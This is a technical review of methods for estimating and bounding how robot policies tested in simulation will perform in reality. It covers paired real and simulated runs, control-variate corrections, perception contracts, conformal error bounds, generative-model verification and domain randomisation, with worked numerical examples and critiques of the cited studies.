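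Suppose the wheeled robot fails in 3% of real runs and the engineer makes 60 pairs to estimate its success rate. With probability 0.97^60, or 16%, all 60 real runs succeed. The estimated variance is then zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. A 95% interval of this kind therefore contains the true rate at most 84% of the time. SureSim's interval stays wide because it allows for values in the permitted range that have not yet appeared. The problem is worse for rarer failures, since the pairs are even less likely to include one.

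Badithela and colleagues also measured coverage on artificial scores with a known mean. They used 100 pairs, a correlation of 0.97 and up to 10,000 extra predictions, and repeated each setting 100 times. At the less strict confidence levels, the coverage of the control-variate intervals fell below the stated level as the number of predictions grew. At 99% confidence, the intervals were valid and narrower than SureSim's. They argue that the engineer cannot know which case applies.

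The failure in this experiment is larger than the explanation can account for. At 90% confidence, a Chebyshev interval is almost twice as wide as a normal one. For evenly spread scores like these, coverage would drop below 90% only if the variance estimate were nearly four times too small, which should be very rare with 100 pairs. Something in the artificial data or the implementation may have contributed.

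The objection is strongest for success rates and small samples. Luo and colleagues measured continuous quantities, for which an estimated variance of zero is very unlikely, and they suggest setting aside separate data for estimating β. Chebyshev's inequality also gives much wider intervals at high confidence. Moving from 90% to 99.99% confidence makes its interval 32 times as wide, but makes an interval like SureSim's less than twice as wide.

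### Choosing the pairs and the simulated runs

The estimate is unbiased only if the pairs are a random sample of the situations the robot will meet, but engineers often prefer to test difficult ones. Suppose the real robot is 3 seconds slower than the simulated one in narrow passages and 0.3 seconds slower on open floor, and 30% of its runs involve a passage. The true average difference is about 1.1 seconds. If the engineer places 27 of the 50 pairs in passages, the plain average is about 1.8 seconds. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real data collection often favours interesting or safety-critical scenes.

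The extra simulations must also come from the same mix, which was hard to ensure in SureSim's experiments. The repository's objects have no real counterparts, so Badithela and colleagues had to assume that their 120 objects and the repository represent the same population. For π₀ with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the repository objects. The correction therefore moves the estimate from 0.825, the average of the real scores, to about 0.78. If the repository objects are harder than the ones the robot will handle, this shift is a bias that the interval does not account for.

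Badithela and colleagues took two steps that can raise the correlation between real and simulated scores, though neither is necessary for an unbiased estimate. They used the same random seed for each real run and its paired simulated run, so that a policy that generates its motions partly at random would draw the same random numbers in both. They also averaged each simulated score over 20 positions within a 2 cm square around the real position.

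Randomness in the real runs limits that correlation. Suppose a robot succeeds 95% of the time on half of its layouts and 65% on the other half. A simulator that predicted both probabilities exactly would have a correlation of 0.375 with single real outcomes, and could reduce the number of real tests needed by at most 14%. Averaging five real trials per layout raises the correlation to 0.67, but with such a simulator, 60 layouts with five trials each give no more precision than 300 layouts with one trial each. The correlation of 0.72 for SureSim's first policy also came from averages of five trials, so it is not comparable with a correlation from single trials.

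As with conformance, the pairs have to be separate from any data used to tune the simulator, and a retrained policy needs new pairs.

### Three sets of 20 pairs

In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the method to compare π₀ with its successor π₀.₅. A Franka arm had to grasp a block shaped like the letter E. They scanned the workspace with a phone to build the simulated scene, and collected three sets of 20 pairs, 1,000 extra simulations and 300 separate real runs for each policy. The 300 real runs served as the reference.

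| Policy | Reference | Real runs only, three sets | Corrected estimates, three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 65.0% | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% |
| π₀ | 60.3% | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% |

The standard deviation across the sets fell from 11.5 to 2.6 percentage points for π₀.₅ and from 5.8 to 2.9 for π₀. Xu and colleagues conclude that the correction makes small hardware tests substantially more stable.

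Their own counts of agreement between simulated and real runs, however, suggest that the correction should make the estimates less precise. For π₀.₅, both runs succeeded in 29 of the 60 pairs and both failed in 12, while the two runs disagreed in the other 19. The correlation is 0.32 for π₀.₅ and 0.48 for π₀. For π₀.₅, the variance is 0.31 for the differences between paired scores and 0.22 for the real scores. By the formula, a corrected estimate from 20 pairs should therefore have a standard error of 12 points, compared with 10 for the real runs alone. The correction should also slightly increase the error for π₀, so the close agreement among three estimates may be luck. Choosing the best weight would have prevented this increase, but at these correlations it would reduce the standard error from the real runs alone by only 5% for π₀.₅ and 12% for π₀.

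### Choosing real tests where they tell most

Badithela and colleagues chose their real tests uniformly at random, but they suggest running more of them where simulation and reality differ most. This need not bias the estimate. If the engineer places 27 of the 50 pairs in passages, averaging those pairs and the other 23 separately, then weighting the averages by 30% and 70%, gives the correct 1.1 seconds.

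Choosing how to divide the pairs between passages and open floor can even improve the estimate. If the differences have a standard deviation of 2.5 seconds in passages and 0.9 on open floor, the best split of the 50 pairs is 27 in passages and 23 on open floor. The standard error of the average difference then falls from 0.28 to 0.20 seconds. The engineer needs a rough estimate of both standard deviations beforehand and has to know how common passages are.

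Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, choose real tests one at a time, without a simulator. They fit a statistical model that predicts a policy's score from the object's position, the table height and the camera viewpoint. After each run, they update the model and pick the setting they expect to be most informative. They checked the method with 2,331 real tests on three tasks and found that it typically needs 20 to 40% fewer trials than random testing. But the resulting estimate of the policy's performance is a prediction from the fitted model. The intervals described above do not apply to the plain average of the test scores, because the tests are not a random sample.

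In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Chen, Mahboob and Weng argue that bias correction cannot take full advantage of plentiful simulated data, because real data remain scarce. They use a collection of random simulators to set the weight of each real run in the average. On a small robot arm, this estimated placement accuracy better than an ordinary average did, although the simulators had no connection with the robot or its task. Their theorem requires the reduction in variance to exceed the squared bias that the weights introduce. If the weights were independent of the scores, making them unequal could only increase the variance. Any gain therefore requires weights that depend on the scores, which can also bias the result, and an engineer cannot measure that bias without knowing the true mean.

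### Predictors that need no pairs

For some tasks, it is hard to pair a real run with an exact simulated copy. In *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026), a real arm stacks one block on another. Reproducing a run in simulation would require the exact position of both blocks, which the laboratory could not measure without a motion-tracking system. *X4Val* instead replaces the simulated run in each pair with the output of a network that predicts success from a photograph of the starting scene. The network was trained first on 5,000 simulated runs by a different policy and then on 100 real ones.

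The estimate has the same form as before. It is the average prediction over 200 photographs of new scenes, plus the average difference between outcome and prediction on the real runs. To avoid testing the network on its own training data, the researchers split the real runs into groups and predict the outcomes in each group with a network trained on the others. This method, called cross-fitting, lets them use every real run both to train the network and to correct its predictions, which would have helped with the quadruped.

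In the stacking task, the variance fell for every number of groups tested. The largest reduction, 38.4%, came from a driving study that used results from five earlier policies to help evaluate a sixth, with a simulator in place of the real road. Data from other policies, places or simulators can be used to train the network, but the photographs and real runs in the final estimate have to come from the deployment mix.

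### Video models as the cheap source

A video world model is a neural network that predicts the camera images a robot would see after each action. It can start from a photograph of the real scene, so it needs no 3D models or measured positions. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) lets policies act inside such a model, scores the resulting videos with a second network, and reports a correlation of 0.989 with real evaluations.

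That number cannot be used in the variance formula. As *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) explains, these studies correlate average success rates across policies, whereas the formula needs the correlation between simulated and real outcomes across individual runs of one policy. A simulator that ignored the scene and reported success at random, but at the right rate for each policy, would have a perfect correlation across policies. It would still save no real tests, because its correlation within any one policy would be zero.

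Video models also tend to be too optimistic. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made the tasks look easier than they were. *DreamTrue* (2026) traces such errors to failed grasps after which the video still shows the task completed. Its improved model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator rather than real tests. Paired real tests would remove the average optimism, but the correlation between simulated and real outcomes would stay low because the tests cannot restore the lost information about which runs fail.

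Collecting the data to measure that correlation is feasible. *PiL-World* (2026) starts each real run and its simulated counterpart from the same image, with the same instruction and policy, which is the pairing the correction requires. *Physical AI* describes a study of the video model Veo with over 1,600 real evaluations of eight policy versions. If a study of that size paired every real run with a simulated one, it would have roughly 200 pairs per version, enough to estimate each correlation to within about 0.14.

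## How is the gap bounded when the controller sees the world through cameras or lidar?

So far the real and simulated robots have differed in a handful of numbers, such as position and heading. A camera image contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, and a roadside lidar scan contains tens of thousands of points. A neural network called the perception module usually reduces them to an estimate of a few quantities, and the controller acts on that estimate. Suppose the wheeled robot now has to estimate its position from an on-board camera. The engineer can compare either the real and simulated images or the position estimates computed from them.

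### Why pixel differences mislead

Aljalbout and colleagues list two common measures of the difference between a real and a rendered image. The peak signal-to-noise ratio depends on the average squared difference between corresponding pixels, and the structural similarity index compares local brightness, contrast and structure. Neither depends on what the perception module does with the image.

A simulated image can score as a closer match to the real one and still cause a larger error in the position estimate. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and dimmer lamps darken every pixel by 0.1. The peak signal-to-noise ratio between the old and new images is 20 decibels, but a network trained under varied lighting may still return the same position. Suppose instead that the lighting is right, but the renderer draws the edge of a box 15 pixels too far left. In a 640 by 480 image, this changes about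 3,000 pixels, or 1% of the total. If each changes by 0.5, the ratio is 26 decibels, which counts as a closer match. But with a focal length of 500 pixels, the edge of a box one metre away has moved by 3 cm, and the position estimate may move with it.

The same difficulty arises when real driving scenes are rebuilt in a simulator. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) reports both image measures but notes that they mix the effects of misaligned geometry and unrealistic appearance. The study therefore also trains object detectors on the generated images to test whether these can replace real ones.

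### Bounding the error of the estimate

A perception contract limits how far the estimate may be from the truth, as a function of the true state. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a map M that gives a set M(x) of permitted estimates for each true state x. It must meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and every lighting or weather condition that the contract covers, the perception module's estimate lies in M(x).
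- Correctness: the system satisfies its specification whenever all its estimates lie in M(x), whichever permitted values they take.

If both conditions hold and the model of the robot's motion is right, the real system satisfies the specification. Only the conformance check requires real images. To check correctness, the engineer takes the robot's true position in the simulator, adds an error that the contract permits, and passes the result to the policy.

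Suppose an overhead tracking system records the wheeled robot's true position in real runs, and the camera's estimate is within 0.03 m of it in 95% of frames. To guarantee a true clearance of 0.15 m despite errors of up to 0.03 m, the policy must keep an estimated 0.18 m from every box. To guarantee that it comes within 0.10 m of the goal, it must get within an estimated 0.07 m. A passage between two boxes must be at least 0.36 m wide, instead of the 0.30 m needed with perfect perception.

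However, this contract holds in only 95% of frames, so in a run of 300 frames, an average of 15 fall outside the bound. Perception errors tend to persist because successive frames show nearly the same scene, so multiplying the per-frame rates would not give the correct probability that a whole run stays within the bound. As with one-step errors, the 95% rate therefore gives no useful guarantee for a whole run.

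The solution is to record the largest error in each run, as with trajectory distances. Suppose the largest error across 59 real runs is 5 cm. We can then be 95% confident that the error stays within 5 cm in at least 95% of new runs. The policy has to keep an estimated 0.20 m from the boxes, and the narrowest usable passage is 0.40 m. If the simulated motion is accurate and the policy is correct for every sequence of errors up to 5 cm, at least 95% of real runs succeed, with the same 95% confidence.

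Persistence also matters if the engineer draws simulated errors at random. Averaging ten independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 cm, reduces the standard deviation to about 0.5 cm. But if a glossy box shifts all ten estimates by 3 cm in the same direction, the average is shifted by 3 cm too. A simulation that draws each error independently will make a policy that averages its estimates look too safe. Replaying whole error sequences from real runs avoids this.

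As with conformance, the 59 runs could have tested the specification directly. A contract is more useful when error data are easier or safer to collect than runs of the final policy. For example, someone can push the robot around the floor by hand or record camera images from a car with a human driver.

### Contracts for lane keeping and landing

Early work on perception contracts started from the safety requirement. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) studied a car that keeps its lane using the lane-detection network LaneNet, and a robot that follows rows of corn. They fitted a piecewise linear function to the network's typical output for each true position, then computed the largest set of estimates around that output that would keep the vehicle safe. The vehicle is therefore safe as long as the network's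 estimates stay inside this set, but how often the real network's estimates do so remains open.

Hsieh and colleagues answered this question only statistically. The match was above 90% in some conditions but poor in others, partly because the proof requires a strict condition to hold at every step. The images came from the Gazebo simulator, but they note that the same sampling would be possible on a real vehicle, at a higher cost.

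Li and colleagues instead fit the contract to data and then restrict the conditions it covers. One regression predicts the typical estimate for each state, and another finds a radius around it within which the desired share of estimates fall. They then compute every state the system could reach with errors inside this radius. If some of these states violate the requirement, the algorithm divides the starting states into smaller groups, drops the lighting conditions where perception is worst, and fits a new contract.

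Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the true conformance can lie below the observed one. For n samples and confidence 1 − δ, the margin is √(ln(1/δ)/2n), the same as the weight g in Vincent and colleagues' bound on the expected cost. A margin of one percentage point at 99.9% confidence therefore requires about 34,500 samples. The inequality applies to a contract chosen before sampling, but Li and colleagues fit theirs to the same samples. This probably matters little with a simple regression and 40,000 samples, and measuring conformance on a separate test set would avoid the problem.

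The main example is an aircraft that lands by locating key points on the runway with a camera. The target was 90% conformance, and observed conformance was 92.4% after 12 rounds of refinement. The refinement also unexpectedly showed that, in nearly normal ambient light, glare from the sun at certain angles made the runway too bright for the network to find the key points.

In 30 simulated landings under the conditions that the algorithm had kept, 98.6% of the estimates conformed to the contract. About 14 estimates per landing did not, and the safety theorem covers only landings in which every estimate conforms. All 30 landings still met the requirement, though one left the set of states that the analysis had computed as reachable. The 30 successes alone put the failure rate under these conditions below 9.5% at 95% confidence. Under the conditions that the algorithm had removed, 8 of 10 landings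 failed.

A second example, a drone flying through gates, had a conformance target of only 70%. All 20 simulated flights under the accepted conditions were safe, while 19 of 20 under other conditions failed. Both examples ran the actual perception code on rendered images, so neither measured conformance with a real camera.

Perception error can be difficult to measure even when the hardware is available. *FalconWing* (2025) describes a light indoor aircraft that landed in 8 of 10 real trials using a vision-based controller. The two failures followed a steep nose-down handover and flicker in the analogue video. The researchers replayed each landing in their simulator, but they had no record of the aircraft's true state in flight, which is needed to calculate the perception error. In *ScenicProver*'s drone example, the computer-checked proof covers the controllers and a filter, but it assumes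 the sensor contracts, which stand in for a manufacturer's accuracy figures.

Contracts can also correct perception while the system is running. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) inverts the contract to find all the true states that could have produced the current estimate, and the controller responds to the most dangerous one. If the wheeled robot estimates 0.22 m to a box and the error is at most 5 cm, it acts as though the distance were 0.17 m. The method was tested on simulated cars following another vehicle, in 45 scenarios where the original system had violated safety. It prevented 33 of the violations, and in the corrected scenarios the cars took only 2.8% longer on average. The paper attributes the other 12 violations to states that the learned inverse contract wrongly left out.

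### Error bounds that vary with the state

A bound of 5 cm everywhere is wasteful if the error reaches 5 cm only beside a glossy box. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, therefore divide the state space into regions with separate bounds. The same group extended the method to several dimensions in a second paper, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025). Both papers use the model

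next state = f(x, u),  y = g(x) + v,  u = π(y)

where f is the known dynamics, g(x) the correct estimate, v the perception error and π the controller.

For each region i, a run's score is its largest error while the system is in that region. Conformal prediction gives a bound that a new run's score exceeds with probability at most αᵢ. By the union bound, the probability that a run exceeds the bound in any region is at most the sum of the αᵢ. A reachability tool then computes every state the system could reach if all errors stayed within their regional bounds. If none of these states is unsafe, a run is safe with probability at least one minus that sum.

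Errors within a run can depend on each other in any way, because each run contributes only one score per region. If the total failure probability of 5% is divided into seven equal shares, each region needs at least 139 calibration runs that pass through it. Dividing the 5% among 90 time steps instead would require 1,799 runs.

Geng and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, a task in which a simulated car must build momentum on one hill to climb another. A network estimated the car's position from an image. With seven regions, the intervals of reachable positions were 21% narrower in total than with the best time-based bounds, but the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48. With only two regions, the intervals were wider than with any of the time-based bounds. Of 2,000 test runs, the seven regional bounds covered 95.2% and the best time-based bounds covered 94.2%, both close to the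 95% target. One detail of the proof is unclear, because the stated 200 starting intervals of width 0.0001 cover only a fifth of the starting range.

The test of the guarantee under "distribution shift" used blurred images, but the calibration runs had the same blur, and only the network's training images lacked it. The test therefore shows that the method can bound the errors of a network that wasn't trained on blurred images, but not that the bounds still hold when the images change after calibration.

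The second test was a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner with a 21-beam lidar. Compared with the time-based bounds, the analysis raised the guaranteed distance from the walls from 20.0 cm to up to 21.1 cm and shrank the total reachable area by only 0.5%. The data again came from simulation, and the car model did not include wheel slip.

To apply such a guarantee to a real car, the engineer has to calibrate on real runs with the same controller and the same mix of starting conditions. Waite and colleagues leave calibration with a different controller to future work. The need for real runs with the same controller limits the benefit, because 139 such runs without a failure would directly show a success rate of at least 97.9% at 95% confidence.

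### When the controller chooses the view

Perception errors, like one-step errors, depend on which states the controller visits. Suppose the engineer measures errors along the wheeled robot's usual path and then enlarges every box on its map by 5 cm to allow for them. The robot now takes a wider path and sees the boxes from new angles, where the error may be 8 cm. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) call this closed-loop distribution shift in *Perceive With Confidence*. The calibration causes the shift, even if the room and the camera stay the same.

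They address this by scoring rooms instead of frames or runs. Each calibration room's score is the smallest enlargement of the detected boxes that encloses all the furniture from every robot position they consider. Conformal prediction over the rooms then gives an enlargement that works in most new rooms, whatever route the robot takes. With 400 calibration rooms, enlarging the boxes by the largest score works in about 98.9% of new rooms, at 99% confidence. In practice, they check a fixed sample of the positions that the planner can use, because they cannot check every one.

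Enlarged boxes can block the robot's way, but the robot can shrink them as it moves by keeping only the space where the boxes from all views so far overlap. This overlap still contains the real obstacle because the bound holds for all considered views of a room at once. If each frame had a separate 95% guarantee instead, every new view would add another chance of cutting away part of a real obstacle.

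Dixit and colleagues compared their method with one that calibrates on the average error over positions. In 100 simulated rooms with chairs, their method kept the rate of missed obstacles below the permitted level, while the average-based method exceeded that level at every setting they tried. The shift can also raise conformance. In Li and colleagues' landing example, it rose from 92.4% on the sampled states to 98.6% on the states the aircraft visited.

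Dixit and colleagues also tested a real quadruped in 30 chair layouts, and report up to 40% better safety than the baselines across their experiments. With 30 layouts, a collision-free record would show only that the success rate is at least about 90%, at 95% confidence. Any stronger guarantee depends on the calibration, which assumes that new rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. The guarantee also requires that the robot know its position and that nothing in the room move.

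### A generator in place of the camera

Unlike contracts, which remove the images from the analysis, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) keeps them and replaces the camera with a neural network. The controller steers a taxiing aircraft using 8 by 16 pixel greyscale images from a camera on the wing. The network that replaces the camera is the generator of a generative adversarial network, which learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two latent variables that represent other visual variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.

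Connecting the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool calculated the smallest and largest steering commands over all states in the cell and all values of the latent variables. They used these ranges to compute which cells the aircraft could enter next. The analysis showed that the aircraft would stay on the runway from any starting position across its width if the heading error was reasonably small. The aircraft would settle near the centre within 16 seconds if it started with a heading error below 10 degrees.

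The analysis allows the worst image at every step, so errors that persist from one step to the next don't invalidate the guarantee. But the guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. One version of the generator made only images of the gaps between centreline dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered images of the dashes. Katz and colleagues also excluded the outer 36% of the latent space because the images there had visible defects.

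They checked the generator by finding the closest image it could make to each training image. The distances were small for the version they used, but not zero. A distance of 1 can mean that one pixel changed from white to black, or that all 128 pixels changed by 0.09. The controller may react very differently to these two changes, so the check has the same weakness as other pixel measures. The "true" images came from a flight simulator and covered 200 metres of one runway.

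Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, allow for imperfect generated images. They assume that every real image lies within a distance ε of some image that the generator can make for the same state. If the controller is safe for all images within ε of a generated one, it is safe for the real images too. They call the guarantee semi-probabilistic because it covers the worst visual conditions but only a random starting state. If V of N sampled starting states pass verification, then with confidence 1 − δ,

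probability of a safe run ≥ V/N − √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

For the 2,000 starting states and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.030, so the formula cannot guarantee more than 97.0%. If all 2,000 passed, the worst-of-N formula would guarantee 99.85%.

The weak point is the assumption about ε, which must hold for every real image. Ma and colleagues check it by searching for the best match to each image in a test set and averaging the squared pixel errors. The average fell quickly as they added latent variables, but it can be low even if a few images, such as a runway in glare, have no close match. The main text gives no value for ε. Adding latent variables makes the assumption more plausible, but it also enlarges the set of images for which the controller must be safe.

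Ma and colleagues tested their training method on three simulated systems (a taxiing aircraft, a car and a drone) and on a real one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city. For the real car, they adjusted the image generator using 400 labelled real photographs. Even if 400 further photographs all had matches within ε, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 99.3% of such images do. In all four settings, the method gave higher guaranteed safety probabilities than the existing methods they compared it with. But the safety limit for the real car was 1.0 m from the lane centre. A 3.7 m lane is 37 cm wide at one-tenth scale, so unless the limit refers to full-size distances, the car could leave its lane and still count as safe.

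Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method so far requires small greyscale images and few latent variables. Geng and colleagues question more generally whether generative models are valid substitutes for the real environment.

### Measuring the gap at the detector's output

Rendered images can still help to establish a contract if the engineer measures how much they change the perception module's output. For a real and a rendered image from the same position,

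|real estimate − truth| ≤ |rendered estimate − truth| + |real estimate − rendered estimate|

Thousands of rendered images can be used to bound the first term on the right, and only the second term needs paired images. If the wheeled robot's estimates from rendered images are within 3 cm of the truth, and its estimates from the real and rendered images in each pair are within 2 cm of each other, then its error on real images is at most 5 cm. The second bound again has to hold over whole runs.

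Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, compare how well a detector does on each object in a real picture and on its synthetic counterpart. They used the measure to find the most realistic way of generating images of lunar rocks. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) shows, with a detector for traffic cones, that results normally differ somewhat even among real images. It uses that difference as a baseline for judging the difference between real and synthetic images.

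Recent lidar work has traced the gap to specific causes. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) concerns a competition based on digital twins, detailed simulated copies, of road intersections in Hannover and Los Angeles. Competitors may train detectors only on synthetic scans, and the organisers score them on real ones. Four differences between the twins and the real data determined the score:

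- The twins had no walking pedestrians.
- A twin scan had about 220,000 points, while the test scans had been cut to 50,000.
- Simulated objects were smaller and sparser than real ones, and the boxes that marked them were tighter.
- The Hannover twin was offset from the real sensor's coordinates.

Correcting the synthetic data for these differences improved the score more than any change to the detector. Another competition entry, *Solution for UCF UrbanTwin V2X-Real Track* (2026), started from 10,000 twin scans but did not train its four final detectors directly on the raw scans.

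Only some of these differences come from the simulated sensor. The missing pedestrians reflect a different mix of situations, and the tighter boxes reflect a labelling convention that may not affect safety. A single detection score combines all these differences, so it cannot serve as the error bound in a contract. A contract for a car that relies on such a roadside detector would have to limit how often the detector misses a pedestrian at a given distance, and for how many consecutive scans. A twin without walking pedestrians provides no data on either.

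## Does success across many randomised simulators guarantee anything about the real one?

An engineer who cannot measure how far a simulator is from the real system can use domain randomisation, which means training or testing a policy across many simulators with randomly drawn physical or visual parameters. If the wheeled robot copes with every simulated floor from slippery to rough, it will presumably cope with the real floor too.

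Domain randomisation began with images. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes how Sadeghi and Levine trained a quadrotor's vision-based controllers in 2016 using only rendered scenes with heavily randomised settings. Tobin and colleagues (2017) used domain randomisation to transfer neural networks from simulation to the real world, and Peng and colleagues (2018) randomised the dynamics of simulated robots. In 2018, OpenAI varied both friction and the appearance of objects to train a robot hand to manipulate objects.

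Engineers calibrate a simulator to the real machine, then randomise its parameters around the calibrated values so that the range of simulators includes the real system. They draw new parameters for every training run. The policy often has a memory, which lets it infer properties such as how slippery the floor is from the first moments of a run and adjust.

### An average over floors

Suppose the engineer draws the friction coefficient uniformly between 0.2 and 1.0 for each run of the wheeled robot, and 59 runs with fresh draws all succeed. By the worst-of-N formula, the failure rate is at most 5% with 95% confidence. That rate is an average over frictions. If p(ξ) is the policy's failure probability in a simulator with parameters ξ, and μ is the distribution the engineer chose, the test shows that

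average of p(ξ) over μ ≤ 0.05

But the real floor has one friction value, ξ*, and the robot's failure rate there is p(ξ*). Suppose the policy always fails when the friction is below 0.24 and never fails otherwise. The average failure rate across the simulators is then exactly 5%, but on a dusty floor with a friction of 0.22 the robot fails in every run.

The average also depends on the chosen range. Extending the range to 1.2, where the wheels grip even better, lowers the average failure rate from 5% to 4%, although neither the policy nor the floor has changed.

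The average failure rate is relevant if the real parameters are themselves drawn from μ. This can be true for a fleet. If a manufacturer has measured friction on its customers' floors and uses that distribution, an average of 5% applies to the fleet as a whole, but 50 of 1,000 robots may still fail constantly. For a single robot, Markov's inequality gives a weaker guarantee: if the average is 1%, at most a tenth of floors can have a failure rate of 10% or more. When there is only one floor and μ expresses the engineer's uncertainty about it, the resulting probability is a degree of belief, only as good as the chosen range.

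The other condition is that the real parameters lie in a known set and the engineer has bounded the worst case over that set. Random draws cannot establish the worst case because they can miss a narrow band of bad frictions, but a grid of evenly spaced frictions can if the engineer knows a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the robustness value changes with friction. Suppose that, for a fixed start and goal, the value changes by at most 2 cm when the friction changes by 0.01. If the engineer tests 81 frictions spaced 0.01 apart, every friction in the range is within 0.005 of a tested one, so a worst tested value of 6 cm guarantees at least 5 cm across the range. With five parameters and 81 values of each, the grid would need about 3.5 billion simulators.

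### When randomised training has a bounded loss

Chen and colleagues ask how far the real-world reward of a policy trained by domain randomisation can fall below that of the best policy for the real system. They model each of M simulators as a Markov decision process, with states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. They assume that one simulator exactly matches the real system, that the policy has memory, and that training finds the policy with the highest average reward across the simulators.

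The proof starts from an imaginary policy that identifies which simulator it is in and acts accordingly. Suppose this policy loses at most C in every simulator. The trained policy has an average reward at least as high, so its average loss is also at most C, and its losses across the M simulators sum to at most MC. Since no loss can be negative, the loss in any one simulator, including the real system, is at most MC.

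Calculating C for runs of H steps gives a loss of at most the order of

D √( M³ H log(MH) )

where D bounds the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. The loss per step therefore shrinks as runs get longer. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one situation, the policy can identify the real system quickly, and the total loss grows only with powers of log H. Chen and colleagues also prove that when the simulators can be very similar, no policy can avoid a loss of order √(DMH) in the worst case.

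These results guarantee little about short runs. With ten simulators, D = 10 and the unstated constant set to 1, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 1.7 million steps. At a tenth of a second per step, that is almost two days of driving.

The limit on D is a more serious restriction for safety, because it requires the robot to be able to recover from every state, and a robot that falls down a staircase and breaks cannot recover. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption the loss can grow in proportion to H, which is the fastest it can grow for any policy. A policy may have to try out the floor to learn how slippery it is, and the theorem assumes that the robot can recover from any accident while doing so.

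For a continuous range of parameters, no single simulator has positive probability, so Chen and colleagues require the policy's reward to vary smoothly near the real system. The factor M then becomes one over the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality. The same reasoning applies to failure rates. If a share ν of simulators lies within distance r of the real parameters, and the failure rate has Lipschitz constant L there, then

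p(ξ*) ≤ (average failure rate)/ν + L r

Suppose the average failure rate across the simulators is 1%, and the failure rate changes by at most one percentage point when the friction changes by 0.01. If 15% of the simulators are within r = 0.06 of the real friction, the real failure rate is at most 1%/0.15 + 6%, or about 13%. With three parameters and 15% of each range close enough, the fraction of simulators that are close enough in all three, ν, is only 0.3%, and the bound exceeds 100%.

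### Averages in linear control

The average gives more protection when a failure can have an unlimited cost. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and command, plus noise, and whose cost is a sum of squares. Slides by Matni, Pappas and Recht, in *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, illustrate the problem with a three-variable system. Without control, a deviation can grow by 2.4% per step, or elevenfold in 100 steps.

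The engineer estimates the unknown coefficients from real data and can then design a controller in three ways:

- Certainty-equivalent control treats the estimate as correct.
- Robust control minimises the worst cost over a confidence region around the estimate.
- Domain randomisation minimises the average cost over systems drawn uniformly from that region.

Fujinami and colleagues prove that, with a suitable sampling distribution, the performance gap between domain randomisation and the optimal controller shrinks at the best possible rate as data accumulate, which is also the rate for certainty-equivalent control. With little data, robust control does better because it can stabilise the system even from a coarse estimate of it.

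An unstable linear system has infinite cost over an unlimited horizon. A controller that left even 1% of the region unstable would therefore have infinite average cost, so minimising the true average rules it out. If each failure counted as 1 instead, that 1% would barely change the average. Even with infinite costs, an algorithm that averages over a finite sample of systems may miss a small unstable part of the region.

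A worst-case argument can also use the confidence region as its set of possible systems, because the region contains the real coefficients with a stated probability. This works only if the real system is linear. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) proves that its algorithm keeps the sampled systems stable as it lowers their average cost, but leaves nonlinear systems and guarantees from finite data to future work.

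### Fitting the distribution to real data

Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, use existing real data to choose which simulators to draw. They fit a normal distribution over simulator parameters by choosing the one that makes N recorded transitions most likely, where each transition consists of a state, an action and the next state. As N grows, the fitted distribution converges to a single point at the true parameters.

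The theorem assumes that the true parameters belong to the simulator family and lie in a known bounded region. The transition probabilities must vary continuously with the parameters, and the recorded transitions must not be too improbable under any candidate distribution. The data must also distinguish the true parameters from every alternative. If the wheeled robot only drove straight, its data contain nothing about slip in turns, and the fit converges to a set of equally good explanations. Fickinger and colleagues cannot say how large that set is. If no simulator in the family is correct, the fit converges to the distribution that best explains the data, which can still be wrong about untested situations.

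With enough data, more than half of the fitted distribution lies within any chosen distance r of the true parameters. This makes ν at least 0.5 in the failure-rate bound above, so an average failure rate of 1% across the simulators bounds the real failure rate by 2% + Lr, however many parameters there are. But the theorems do not give the amount of data needed.

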